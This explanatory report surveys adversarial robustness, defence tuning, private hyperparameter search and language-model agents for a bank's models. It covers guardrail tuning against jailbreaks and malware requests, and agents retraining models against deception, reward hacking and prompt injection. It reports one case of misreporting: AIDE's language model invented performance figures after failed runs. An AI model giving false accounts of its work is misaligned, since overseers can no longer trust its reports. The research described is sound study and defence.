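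Wu and colleagues adversarially trained the same 6,466 architectures. They report that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM ranged from about 40 to 70 per cent. This must refer to the smaller of their two attack sizes, 3/255, since the best network reaches only 53.7 per cent at 8/255. They also simulated searches with 150 candidates each, again 100 times, and the figures for these searches are for attacks of 8/255.

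| | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Best network overall | 53.7% | 48.2% |
| Local search, scored by PGD | 53.5% | 48.1% |
| Local search, scored by clean accuracy | 53.3% | 47.8% |
| Random search, scored by PGD | 52.0% | 47.1% |
| Random search, scored by clean accuracy | 52.0% | 47.0% |

The crudest search comes within 1.2 points of the optimum under PGD. Random search does well because 150 random draws have a 78 per cent chance of including at least one of the best 1 per cent of architectures, and the best architectures in this space differ little. Scoring candidates by PGD instead of clean accuracy gained only 0.1 to 0.3 points. Both versions need adversarial training for every candidate, so skipping the PGD scoring saves the smaller part of the computation.

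Comparing the two benchmarks shows whether a search can rank networks after normal training instead of adversarially training them. The table gives the rank correlation between each of three scores measured after normal training and accuracy under PGD attack after adversarial training. A correlation of 1 means the score and the accuracy put the networks in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

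| Score after normal training | Correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy | 0.382 |

Accuracy under PGD after normal training is the worst predictor of robustness after adversarial training, even though it looks the most relevant. One likely reason is that nearly all normally trained networks score close to zero under PGD at 8/255, so their ranking is mostly noise. Clean accuracy predicts robustness much better, but that correlation is measured over the whole search space, including many architectures that barely work. Wu and colleagues found that rankings by clean and robust accuracy agree well for poor networks but less well near the top, where a search has to choose.

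In both benchmarks, the best networks tend to stack convolutions, and they have no convolution on the direct connection from the cell's input to its output. Rankings also carried over well between datasets in Wu and colleagues' results, so a search on small images may also work for larger ones. But all 6,466 architectures are small, and each team used a single training recipe. A similar benchmark for large modern networks would take far more computation.

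### Networks searched for accuracy alone

Most architecture searches ignore attacks, and two early studies suggested that this makes the resulting networks more vulnerable. *On the Security Risks of AutoML* (2021) compared ten networks found by search with seven designed by hand and found the searched networks generally more vulnerable to several kinds of attack. The two groups had similar accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, at 96.7 to 97.2 per cent for the searched networks and 95.1 to 96.8 per cent for the hand-designed ones.

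*On Adversarial Robustness* (Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) compared five networks found by architecture search with five designed by hand, all on CIFAR-10 and without adversarial training. Under FGSM, the searched networks were mostly more accurate, at 52 to 66 per cent against 50 to 54. Under ten-step PGD, they fell to between 3 and 11 per cent, while the hand-designed networks stayed between 20 and 26. A search scored by FGSM would have ranked NSGA-Net (66 per cent) above DenseNet-169 (54 per cent), although DenseNet-169 was more than twice as accurate under PGD. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, the hand-designed networks were more accurate under every attack.

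The size of that gap is doubtful, because the figures for the hand-designed networks are unusually high. Mok and colleagues found that the accuracy of normally trained networks falls to nearly zero under PGD. In Jung and colleagues' tests, networks chosen for clean accuracy kept about 19 per cent accuracy under APGD, even though the attack was an eighth as large. Ten PGD steps may have been too few, or the attack may have differed in some detail.

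Since then, the disadvantage has largely disappeared in experiments with adversarial training. In Mok and colleagues' comparison, DARTS, which searches for accuracy, beat both hand-designed networks, and P-DARTS beat one of them. NSGA-Net, which also came from a search that did not consider attacks, beat NERO-Net in 2026. Searching for accuracy alone therefore seems a problem mainly for teams that deploy the network without any defence. These later results cover only altered inputs, so they do not show whether searched networks are weaker against the other attacks in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*.

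### How much the architecture contributes

The experiments above allow a rough comparison of how much different changes affect robustness. Each figure is the share of all CIFAR-10 images classified correctly under PGD at 8/255. The number of PGD steps varies between rows, so only the difference within a row is meaningful.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial instead of normal training (NSGA-Net) | 0% | 43% |
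| RobNet-large-v2 instead of WideResNet, at similar size | 46.9% | 50.3% |
| RobNet-large instead of DenseNet-121, at similar size | 47.5% | 49.2% |
| Five times as many parameters (RobNet-large to v2) | 49.2% | 50.3% |
| Different weight decay in training (AdvRush) | 53.1% | 54.6% |
| Best architecture instead of random search (Wu and colleagues) | 47.1% | 48.2% |

Adversarial training has a far larger effect than anything else in the table. Among adversarially trained networks, a better architecture adds one to five points (the five is RobNet-free's lead over DenseNet-121), which is comparable to what a larger network or a better training setting can add. A very bad architecture can lose much more, as the bottom of Wu and colleagues' range shows, but people rarely deploy one.

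None of these comparisons varies the amount of training data, and the public leaderboard RobustBench alone cannot show the effect of doing so. RobustBench ranks trained models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, and had almost 100 entries for the per-pixel threat model when Valentim and colleagues looked at it. But two entries can differ in architecture, size, data and training recipe at once, so their ranks do not show which difference made one better than the other.

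Some researchers have studied the size and shape of networks directly instead of searching over connections. Huang, Wang and colleagues varied the width and depth of adversarially trained networks (*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, 2021). According to Valentim and colleagues, the results suggest that making a network's last stage narrower and shallower can improve robustness, so extra capacity is not always useful. *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a later project that derived design rules from a large study on CIFAR-10 and used them to produce RobustResNets, a family of four networks whose computing needs differ by a factor of eight.

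For a bank with a limited budget, rules like these are more practical than a new search. The bank can take a published design of the right size, use its computation for adversarial training, and run AutoAttack on the result. A search makes more sense if the network has to meet unusual limits that no published design meets, such as running on a cheap scanner in each branch.

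## Choosing and tuning defences and private training

A bank that takes a published network still has to choose how to protect it. The search then keeps the architecture fixed and varies protections such as the adversarial training settings, the filters around the model, or the noise that hides individual borrowers' records.

### The settings of adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises, over the network's weights, the maximum loss that a permitted change to the input can cause. PGD looks for the worst change $r$ by repeating the update

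$$r \leftarrow \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(r + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_{r}\,\ell(f_{\theta}(x+r), y)\right)\right),$$

in which $\ell$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ keeps the change within the attack size $\varepsilon$.

The attack size is part of the threat model, so the bank should set it from what a borrower could plausibly do to a scan. A search that rewards only clean accuracy would tend to choose an attack size near zero. The other settings can be tuned. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, found that a few of them largely determine whether adversarial training works, and that no single combination works everywhere. They proposed a search that maximises robustness while keeping the loss of accuracy within a set limit. The bank might limit a fairness gap in a similar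 way.

*Hyper-parameter Tuning for Adversarially Robust Models* (Mendes, Romano and Garlan, 2023) is the most thorough study of these settings covered here. The experiments used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained on photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Training usually starts with a phase on clean inputs, which saves computation, followed by one with attacks. The two phases can have different learning rates, momentum (how far each update continues the previous ones) and batch sizes.

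| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate, in each phase | 0.1 or 0.01 |
| Momentum and batch size, in each phase | two values each |
| Attack size | 2 to 12 out of 255, two values per dataset |
| Step size of PGD | 0.01 or 0.001 |
| Number of PGD steps | 1, 5, 10 or 20 |
| Share of training spent on the adversarial phase | 0, 30, 50, 70 or 100% |
| Share of attacked inputs in each batch of that phase | 30, 50, 70 or 100% |

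They tried 19,208 configurations in all, including shorter training runs, which took about 50,000 GPU hours.

They first asked whether the two phases need separate settings. Separate settings enlarge the search space eightfold, from 320 to 2,560 configurations, so the gain has to justify the larger search. When they tuned for clean error, the best configuration with separate settings had on average 9 per cent less clean error than the best with shared settings. The average reduction in adversarial error, when they tuned for adversarial error, was 5 per cent. These reductions are relative, so a 5 per cent reduction would lower an adversarial error of 50 per cent to 47.5 per cent. The largest gain, about 30 per cent, came from ResNet-18 with the larger attack size and only 30 per cent of training spent on attacks.

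Part of the average gain could be luck. The larger space contains the smaller one, so its best result can't be worse. It also has eight times as many candidates, so noise alone would make its best one look somewhat better.

The paper's abstract gives much larger reductions, of up to 80 per cent in clean error and 43 per cent in adversarial error. These come from a different comparison, between keeping and changing the setting for the adversarial phase after the clean phase has been completed with some setting, good or bad. A bank that downloads a trained network and hardens it is in roughly this position. The figures are maxima, but large reductions were not rare on SVHN, where clean error fell by at least 50 per cent in the top tenth of cases at the smaller attack size and by at least 65 per cent at the larger one. In the ten cases with the largest gains, the better models used lower learning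 rates and smaller batches in the adversarial phase. Mendes and colleagues suggest that a network that already classifies clean images well needs only small adjustments.

The PGD settings can change during training. Dong and colleagues describe TRG-ASO, which uses a genetic algorithm to adjust them from one phase to the next, and EMO-GAT, which evolves the mix of attacked examples so that the model resists several kinds of attack.

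### Cheap attacks as a first filter

Training every candidate against 20-step PGD wastes computation on settings that a weaker attack would show to be poor. Mendes and colleagues therefore treated the number of PGD steps as a resource the search can limit, as Hyperband does with training time. They first checked whether training with fewer steps ranks candidates in a similar order to training with 20.

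On ImageNet, the correlation in error was above 0.95 even for FGSM, which takes a single step. On the other two datasets, it was above 0.8 for five or ten steps but fell as low as 0.53 for FGSM. The median saving in training time on ImageNet was 54 per cent with FGSM, 42 per cent with five steps and 28 per cent with ten. Training time falls by a smaller proportion than the number of steps because part of the training uses clean inputs.

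They then added the number of PGD steps to taKG, a Bayesian optimisation method that can vary several kinds of partial training at once. For each trial, it picks a configuration, a number of passes through the data and a number of PGD steps. Its surrogate uses these partial results to predict how the configuration would do with full training and 20 steps. The search minimised the plain average of clean and adversarial error.

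This version matched the final results of three other methods in less time. On SVHN, it was 2.1 times faster than taKG without the extra option, 3.7 times faster than Hyperband and 5.4 times faster than ordinary Bayesian optimisation. On ImageNet, the speed-ups were 1.3, 2.0 and 2.5. On CIFAR-10, it took 22 hours to match the result that taKG without the option reached in 32. Varying only the number of PGD steps worked less well than varying only the number of passes through the data, so attacks with fewer steps are a supplement to early stopping.

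The largest speed-up came on SVHN, where low-compute and full training agreed least. A surrogate can learn how well low-compute results predict full-training results, which a simple rule such as "drop the worst half after FGSM" cannot do. For a bank that uses such a rule, five attack steps would be a safer first filter than FGSM's single step.

Single-step training can also fail abruptly. In catastrophic overfitting, the model keeps its accuracy against FGSM while its accuracy against PGD collapses. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Lin, 2025) traces this to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let the network handle the single-step attack without becoming robust. In one experiment with an attack size of 16/255, the collapse came in the ninth pass through the data. A filter that stopped after eight passes would have missed it, and one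 that ran longer might have dropped settings that work well with PGD.

### Tuning for one attacker or two

The best settings also depend on how the attacker works. In a transfer attack, the attacker alters an input to fool his own model and hopes that it also fools the bank's. In a query attack, he sends many versions to the bank's model and learns from its answers. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) found that a lower learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64 per cent, while a higher rate improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28 per cent.

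A bank that tuned its payslip reader only against transfer attacks could therefore make the reader easier to fool for anyone who can submit scans repeatedly. It might do better to limit the number of submissions and then tune against transfer attacks. Zimmer and Karame also searched for settings that help against both kinds of attack, and found the best compromise in models whose training was distributed over several machines.

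### Choosing and combining defences

Besides adversarial training, a search could pick from a library of input filters, detectors of altered inputs and repairs for trained models. Dong and colleagues conclude that evolutionary search rarely replaces such defences and mostly chooses their settings in an outer loop. This loop sometimes runs after deployment. One face recognition system runs a small search on each incoming image to evolve a set of noise-removal strategies.

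There is little evidence for choosing whole combinations of defences automatically. One difficulty is that defences can undo each other. For example, an owner may plant a hidden backdoor in a model to recognise stolen copies, but a later defence that removes backdoors would remove this one too. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) presents Def\Con, a set of yes-or-no questions for predicting such conflicts. If two defences act at the same stage, the question is whether the second makes changes throughout the model or data. If they act at different stages, the question is whether the first depends on a weakness that the second removes.

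Def\Con correctly predicted whether defences would conflict for 27 of 30 combinations on two image datasets. A simpler rule that checks only whether the defences share a stage was right for 18. A search could use Def\Con to discard bad combinations before training anything. However, 30 cases are few, and avoiding a conflict is a much weaker result than finding the best combination.

Yang, El Rajab and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling AutoML for Zero-Touch Network Security*, come closer to a complete automated system. Their AutoML pipeline chose and tuned a network intrusion detector, which reached F1 scores of 99.6 and 99.9 per cent on two datasets. Three kinds of attack lowered its scores to between 3 and 59 per cent on one dataset and between 0.1 and 70 per cent on the other. A second model then found and removed the altered samples from the training data, and retraining the detector restored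 its scores to at least 99.4 per cent.

This recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. Yang and colleagues trained each filter on samples from the same attack it was tested on, so the results don't show how well it would recognise a new one. They also report measuring the drop on altered samples but the recovery on the test set. Removing nearly all the altered samples restores nearly the original training data, so a high score on ordinary test traffic is unsurprising. They say that AutoML for protecting models needs more research.

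Many defences have failed under stronger testing after publication because their designers had not found an effective attack by hand (*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, 2021). Scoring a library of defences against a fixed list of attacks has the same weakness, since the list may lack an effective attack. A library also limits the search to defences that someone has already written, whereas a coding agent can write new ones.

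### Safeguards around language models

Suppose the bank also runs a customer chatbot on another company's language model. The bank cannot retrain the model, but it can change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a customer's message. It can also add a filter that blocks harmful answers.

Abdulkadir (2025) treated these safeguards as hyperparameters in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*. Four safety instructions, each switched on or off, and three filter modes gave 48 configurations around Mistral-7B-Instruct. He tested them on 50 requests for malware, 50 jailbreaks (prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety rules) and 50 harmless requests. A classifier judged whether each exchange was harmful.

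With no safeguards in place, the classifier counted 48 per cent of the malware requests and 98 per cent of the jailbreaks as successful attacks. One filter mode reduced the malware figure to 38 per cent, a difference of five prompts. In most configurations with a filter, jailbreak success stayed at about 90 per cent.

That last figure may reflect the classifier more than the chatbot. The classifier that scores the answers also drives the filter, which in "mild" mode replaces any answer with a harm probability of at least 0.5 with a fixed refusal. (The "strict" mode acts only from 0.8, so it lets more through.) If the evaluation also uses a cut-off of 0.5, the filter has already replaced every answer that the evaluation would count as harmful. The 90 per cent would then consist of refusals that the classifier still rates as harmful, presumably because it scores them together with the attacker's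 prompt. Abdulkadir warns that a classifier used in both roles has the same blind spots in each. In this case, the search might not be able to tell a blocked attack from a successful one.

He also compared the full grid with Optuna, a standard tuning program. Optuna found configurations about as good as the best in the grid after 24 trials with ten prompts of each kind. These trials used 720 prompts. He then tested the five best configurations in full, which brought the total to 1,470 prompts, about a fifth of the 7,200 in the full grid.

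Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, add a statistical guarantee. Their safeguard is a second language model that reads each message and answers "block" or "allow", and the search looks for its best system prompt. It solves

$$\max_{p}\ U(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(p) \le \alpha,$$

where $U$ is the share of harmless messages that the prompt $p$ lets through, $R$ is the share of attacks it misses, and $\alpha$ is the limit. Many commercial models return only an answer and no probability, so the bank has no cut-off to adjust, and rewriting the prompt is the main control left.

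The simpler of the two methods, CPS, generates a pool of prompts from training data. It tests each prompt on separate data and calculates an upper confidence limit on its missed-attack rate. It discards every prompt whose limit is not below $\alpha$ and returns the remaining prompt that lets through the largest number of harmless messages. If none remain, it returns nothing.

The confidence limit must account for the number of prompts, because a bad prompt is more likely to pass by luck when many are tested. Suppose the bank wants to be 95 per cent sure that a prompt misses at most 5 per cent of attacks. If only one prompt is tested, it qualifies by blocking all of 59 test attacks, since a prompt that misses 5 per cent of attacks would do so with probability $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$. With 20 prompts, CPS divides the allowed 5 per cent chance of error among them, so each must block all of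 117 attacks, or a correspondingly high share of a larger set.

The other method, CRISP, uses test results to write new prompts. It revises prompts that already qualify to block fewer harmless messages, and revises the others to catch more attacks. To keep the guarantee valid, it limits the search's access to information about the test data. Jawad and colleagues report that certified prompts stayed within the limit on four datasets, and that CRISP helped most when the fixed pool contained no good prompt. But the guarantee assumes that future attacks resemble the test attacks, so it does not cover new kinds of attack that a customer invents after studying the chatbot.

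### Clipping and noise in private training

Differential privacy limits how much any borrower's record can affect the result of training, and the search itself can weaken this protection. The usual method for training a network privately is DP-SGD, which changes each training step in two ways. It limits the length of every record's gradient to a bound $C$ (clipping), and it adds random noise to the sum. For a batch of $B$ records with gradients $g_i$, the step uses

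$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}\left(0,\ \sigma^2 C^2 I\right)\right).$$

With $C = 1$, the method shrinks a gradient of length 5 to length 1 and leaves one of length 0.4 unchanged. With a batch of 256 and $\sigma = 1.1$, adding one record moves the average gradient by at most $1/256 \approx 0.0039$, and the noise in each direction is typically about $1.1/256 \approx 0.0043$. The noise can therefore hide whether a particular borrower was in the batch.

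The bound, the amount of noise and the number of steps are additional hyperparameters. A low bound distorts the gradients of unusual borrowers, and a high one requires more noise. The best values for the ordinary settings can also change once there is noise, so a bank that tunes them without privacy may choose the wrong ones.

### How tuning leaks

Many teams tune hyperparameters without privacy, then train once with DP-SGD and report only the $\varepsilon$ of that last run. Papernot and Steinke (2021), in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, show with a constructed example that the chosen hyperparameters can leak information. They trained a simple classifier on 40 points and tuned one setting, the weight on misclassified points. Raising the weight lowered accuracy. After they added eight outliers, accuracy was best at a weight of about 8. Someone who saw only the chosen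 weight could therefore infer that the outliers were in the data.

Making every tuning run private helps, but the privacy losses from the runs can add up. Suppose each run has $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0$, and produces a poor model with probability 50 per cent if a certain borrower's record is in the table and 30.3 per cent if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.65, or $e^{0.5}$, the most that the guarantee allows. If the bank does exactly 20 runs and keeps the best model, the result is poor only when all 20 models are, and the ratio becomes $1.65^{20}$, or about 22,000. The chance of a poor result is only about one in a million even with the record, but differential privacy has to cover every possible result. Papernot and Steinke confirm that for a fixed number of runs $m$, the bound $m\varepsilon$ cannot be improved in general.

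### Stopping after a random number of runs

In 2019, Liu and Talwar found a way to avoid this. The bank draws the number of runs at random and keeps it secret. It picks the settings for each run at random and releases only the best model. A poor result may now mean only that the search stopped early, so it reveals much less about the borrower. If the number of runs follows a geometric distribution, in which the search has the same chance of stopping after every run, the total privacy loss is at most $3\varepsilon$. Papernot and Steinke reduced this to $2\varepsilon$ with a logarithmic distribution, which gives the number of runs $k$ a probability proportional to $(1-\gamma)^k/k$, where $\gamma$ sets the average number of runs.

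If the number of runs in the example above follows a logarithmic distribution with a mean of 20, the probability of a poor result is 15.1 per cent with the record and 7.9 per cent without it, a ratio of 1.9 instead of 22,000. The table compares the guarantees for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ per run. The third column gives the largest factor by which one record can change the probability of any result. The last column, calculated from a formula in their paper, gives the average percentile of the winning model among all the models that a single run might produce.

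| Number of runs | Total $\varepsilon$ | Largest factor | Average percentile of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 1.6 | 50 |
| Exactly 20, simple addition | 10 | 22,026 | 95 |
| Geometric, average 20 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 89 |
| Logarithmic, average 20 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 79 |

The stronger guarantee comes with a worse model on average, because the logarithmic distribution often gives very few runs. With an average of 20 runs, the search stops after a single run 22 per cent of the time and after five or fewer about half the time. Raising the average to 100 leaves the total $\varepsilon$ unchanged in this setting but lifts the average percentile only from 79 to about 85.

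The difference is smaller for real networks than in the table. DP-SGD has a small $\delta$ above zero, so researchers use a finer method of accounting, Rényi differential privacy, under which privacy losses add up more slowly. If each run uses Gaussian noise and has an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.5 at $\delta = 10^{-6}$, exactly 20 runs bring the total to about 12.5 by Papernot and Steinke's formulas. Drawing the number of runs from a logarithmic distribution with a mean of 20 brings the total to about 3.9, so random stopping still avoids most of the increase.

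The finer accounting also allows the number of runs to follow a Poisson distribution, which keeps it close to its average. With an average of 20 runs, the best run reaches the 95th percentile, as it does with a fixed 20 runs, and the privacy loss grows only with the logarithm of the average. Papernot and Steinke tuned the learning rate of a network for handwritten digits, repeated the search 500 times, and found that the Poisson distribution gave the best accuracy for a given level of privacy. Their theoretical comparison also favours it when the privacy budget is small.

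### What private tuning rules out

The guarantee covers only the release of the winning model. AutoML systems usually keep a leaderboard of everything they tried, and a bank that published the leaderboard or the number of runs would lose the benefit of random stopping. The method also needs a rule that ranks any two models. A constraint or a weighted sum provides one, but a Pareto front consists of several models, and releasing them all would weaken the privacy protection more than releasing one. Scoring the models on a separate set of borrowers avoids the further loss of protection that comes from scoring them on the training records.

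Random stopping applies to random search, where earlier results do not affect later choices. Bayesian optimisation and evolutionary search use earlier scores to choose each candidate, so the $2\varepsilon$ and $3\varepsilon$ bounds do not cover them. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, notes that Bayesian tuning is common and calls private tuning "in its infancy". It also describes a simpler approach, which counts each tuning run as an extra pass through the data. This allows any search strategy, but the total privacy loss grows with every run.

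A bank could reduce the problem by first tuning on a public dataset, which uses none of its borrowers' privacy budget, and then running a short private search over the few settings that seem to depend on its own data. Papernot and Steinke recommend that anyone who finds the total privacy loss too high should at least report two values of $\varepsilon$, one for the final training run and one that includes the search.

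## Language-model agents that write the pipeline

In the searches described so far, people write the components and the program chooses among them. A machine learning engineering agent instead uses a language model to write the whole pipeline as a script. It runs the script, reads the score, revises it and keeps the best version.

### Search over code

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe a well-known agent of this kind. AIDE looks for

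$$s^{*} = \operatorname{argmax}_{s \in \mathcal{S}}\ h(s),$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible scripts and $h(s)$ is a single number, such as validation accuracy. It stores every script and its score in a tree, which records which script each new one revises. A fixed rule chooses among three actions:

- Drafting: until AIDE has a set number of first attempts, the language model writes a new script from scratch.
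- Debugging: if a script crashes, the language model gets the error message and tries to repair the script, up to a limited number of times.
- Improving: otherwise, the language model makes one change to a working script, usually the best one.

Making one change at a time shows how much each change affects the score. For the bank's loan table, AIDE might draft a logistic regression that scores 0.71 and a forest that scores 0.74. It would then revise the forest, perhaps by adding a column for debt divided by income, and continue from the new version if the score rose.

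An ordinary AutoML search could add that column only if someone had put the step in the search space. A language model can suggest it because it was trained on a good deal of text about lending. On 16 Kaggle competitions with tabular data, AIDE beat 51 per cent of human entrants on average, compared with 35 per cent for H2O, a conventional AutoML system that had only ten minutes to search.

Code can also contain mistakes that a fixed search space would rule out. For example, a script might use a column that the bank fills in only after a borrower defaults. This would raise the validation score, so the search would keep the script. AIDE also creates its own split between training and validation data, which means the search partly controls how it is scored.

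A language model that writes a pipeline also chooses the columns, a decision otherwise made by people. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten language models to write pipelines for seven sensitive tasks, including credit scoring. The pipelines used sensitive attributes such as race, sex and age about 88 per cent of the time. The models were able to drop useless columns. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, kept 89 per cent of the sensitive attributes but only 11 per cent of irrelevant ones such as favourite colour. The study counted columns in the code and did not measure fairness gaps. Each model wrote its pipeline in one go, without a search.

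### A test on skin cancer

*Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) tests whether asking for fairness in plain language is enough. The instructions come from an imagined dermatologist who wants a program to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones.

The researchers tested AIDE and MLZero, a newer agent from Amazon. They gave both agents Fitzpatrick17k, a set of more than 17,000 images with skin-tone labels. They renamed and shuffled its columns so that the agents could not rely on a memorised solution. They ran each agent seven times with each of four instructions, and each run had 20 steps of up to an hour. They then tested the finished pipelines on a separate set, Diverse Dermatology Images, which has 656 images balanced between light and dark skin.

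The measure of quality was AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen malignant image a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5. The measure of fairness was the difference between the highest and lowest AUC among the skin-tone groups.

Each instruction added detail to the one before. The table shows how the agents' scripts responded.

| Added to the instruction | AIDE | MLZero |
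|---|---|---|
| Nothing about fairness | Ignored skin tone | About half used skin tone as an input |
| "Be fair towards skin tone" | Ignored skin tone | Used skin tone as an input and reweighted classes regardless of skin tone |
| Keep the AUC gap between light and dark skin minimal | 3 of 7 measured fairness and tried to improve it | Much as above, but two also reported AUC by group |
| Possible methods, such as filtering, upsampling and reweighting by group | All 7 measured fairness and intervened, often by reweighting by skin tone | 2 of 7 reweighted by skin tone |

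More detailed instructions changed the code but did not make the results fairer. The agents' pipelines had lower AUC and larger gaps than pipelines written by experts, and their results varied much more. All of them scored at least 10 points of AUC below a panel of three dermatologists. AIDE did better than MLZero on both measures and used about 6 million tokens (the units of text that a language model processes), compared with 86 million for MLZero.

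Richter and colleagues found in their intermediate results that AUC for the darkest skin was often close to chance, even with reweighting. Reweighting adds no new examples, so it can't solve the problem if the training set has too few melanomas on dark skin to learn from.

The expert pipelines considered fairness when choosing which version of the network to keep. They measured how far each version saved during training fell short on overall AUC and on the gap, then kept the one whose larger shortfall was smallest, much as the Tchebycheff method selected the bank's candidate D. The fairest of them also removed duplicate and noisy images before training. The agents' searches mostly select scripts by predictive performance, so an instruction to be fair can change what the language model writes without changing which script is selected.

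AIDE's language model also invented performance figures in its final reports on runs that ended without a working pipeline. A bug in how AIDE launched scripts had made many scripts fail. Richter and colleagues had to repair AIDE themselves, which a dermatologist without programming experience could hardly have done.

One remedy is to keep the calculation away from the language model. In Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026), *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, fixed formulas calculate how much of a difference between groups is due to the sensitive attribute itself, and the language model only writes up the numbers. The results still depend on a person's assumptions. In one analysis of the Adult data, women were about 19 points more likely than men to have a low income, and the direct effect of gender accounted for about 16 of those points. When the researchers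 also adjusted for family relationship and native country and added occupation as an intermediate step, the total effect of gender fell to half a point. (The relationship column has values such as "husband" and "wife", so it largely reveals gender.)

The melanoma study covers one task, and both agents ran on OpenAI models from spring 2025, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are far behind those of late 2026. The choice of model matters a great deal. AIDE's medal rate on MLE-bench was 8.7 per cent with GPT-4o and 16.9 per cent with the stronger o1-preview. It is unclear whether anyone has repeated the melanoma test with a newer model. Bui and colleagues included the somewhat newer GPT-5 Mini, but their test involved no search.

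### Choosing mitigation from a menu

*FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model less freedom. The model examines a table, prepares the data and suggests the sensitive attributes, a fairness metric and a mitigation step from a list of known methods. The user can accept or change each suggestion. An ordinary hyperparameter search then adjusts the chosen method until the fairness gap is close to the user's limit.

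The researchers set a limit of 0.05 on the fairness gap, with a tolerance of 0.01. They tested five language models on the Adult data and on records of US law students, using two mitigation methods and two fairness metrics, which gave 40 results. All 40 gaps were between 0.04 and 0.06, but 23 were above 0.05, so a bank with a firm limit of 0.05 would have to aim lower. Accuracy on Adult was between 82 and 85 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for predicting a low income for everyone.

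These results provide little evidence of how well a language model chooses a mitigation method, because Dai and colleagues fixed the method in each comparison. Accuracy on the Adult dataset varied by only 0.2 points across the five language models when they used one of the two methods with a limit on the demographic parity gap. Most of the performance probably came from the ordinary tuning step. The paper compares FairAgent with conventional approaches but not with human experts, and does not describe an independent test set.

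### Agents that retrain language models

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report much better results on a different kind of task. (An earlier version had the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.) Their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI developer Anthropic, and retrained small language models to correct one of ten failures:

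- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth
- complying with jailbreaks
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the material the model is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

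Social bias comes closest to a fairness gap. Benchmarks for it check, for instance, whether a model describes men and women differently in reference letters.

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research and a shared leaderboard, chose a method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated the share of the safety gap that the method closed,

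$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}},$$

where the baseline is the model's score before training and 1 is a perfect score. If training raises a score from 0.5 to 0.8, it closes 60 per cent of the gap.

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 1 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 60 per cent, but the geometric mean is 20 per cent. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero. An agent therefore cannot make up for neglecting one benchmark with large gains on the others, as it could with a weighted sum.

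The agents knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions. Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents did not know about, and file permissions blocked access to its data. A monitoring model read the code before training and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model. The scoring program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged general knowledge, arithmetic or instruction-following.

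According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26 to 96 per cent of the safety gap, depending on the failure. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The gains mostly carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and to Petri, a tool in which one language model plays out new scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and scores the responses. In the Petri audits, however, the method in the middle of the deception leaderboard did about as well as the winner.

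### The comparison with human researchers

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, and had up to eight hours for each idea. For all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. Giving new groups of agents a human idea as a starting point did not improve their results.

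Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. The scoring rule also penalized first attempts heavily, because an idea scored zero if even one benchmark failed to improve. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check.

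For deception, the size of the agents' lead depends heavily on whether their best method is compared with the average human proposal or the best one. The agents' best method closed 82 per cent of the gap, while the six human proposals closed 20 per cent on average. But Anthropic puts the agents' method only 20 per cent ahead of the best human proposal, which must therefore have closed roughly 60 to 70 per cent. Both of these methods trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure.

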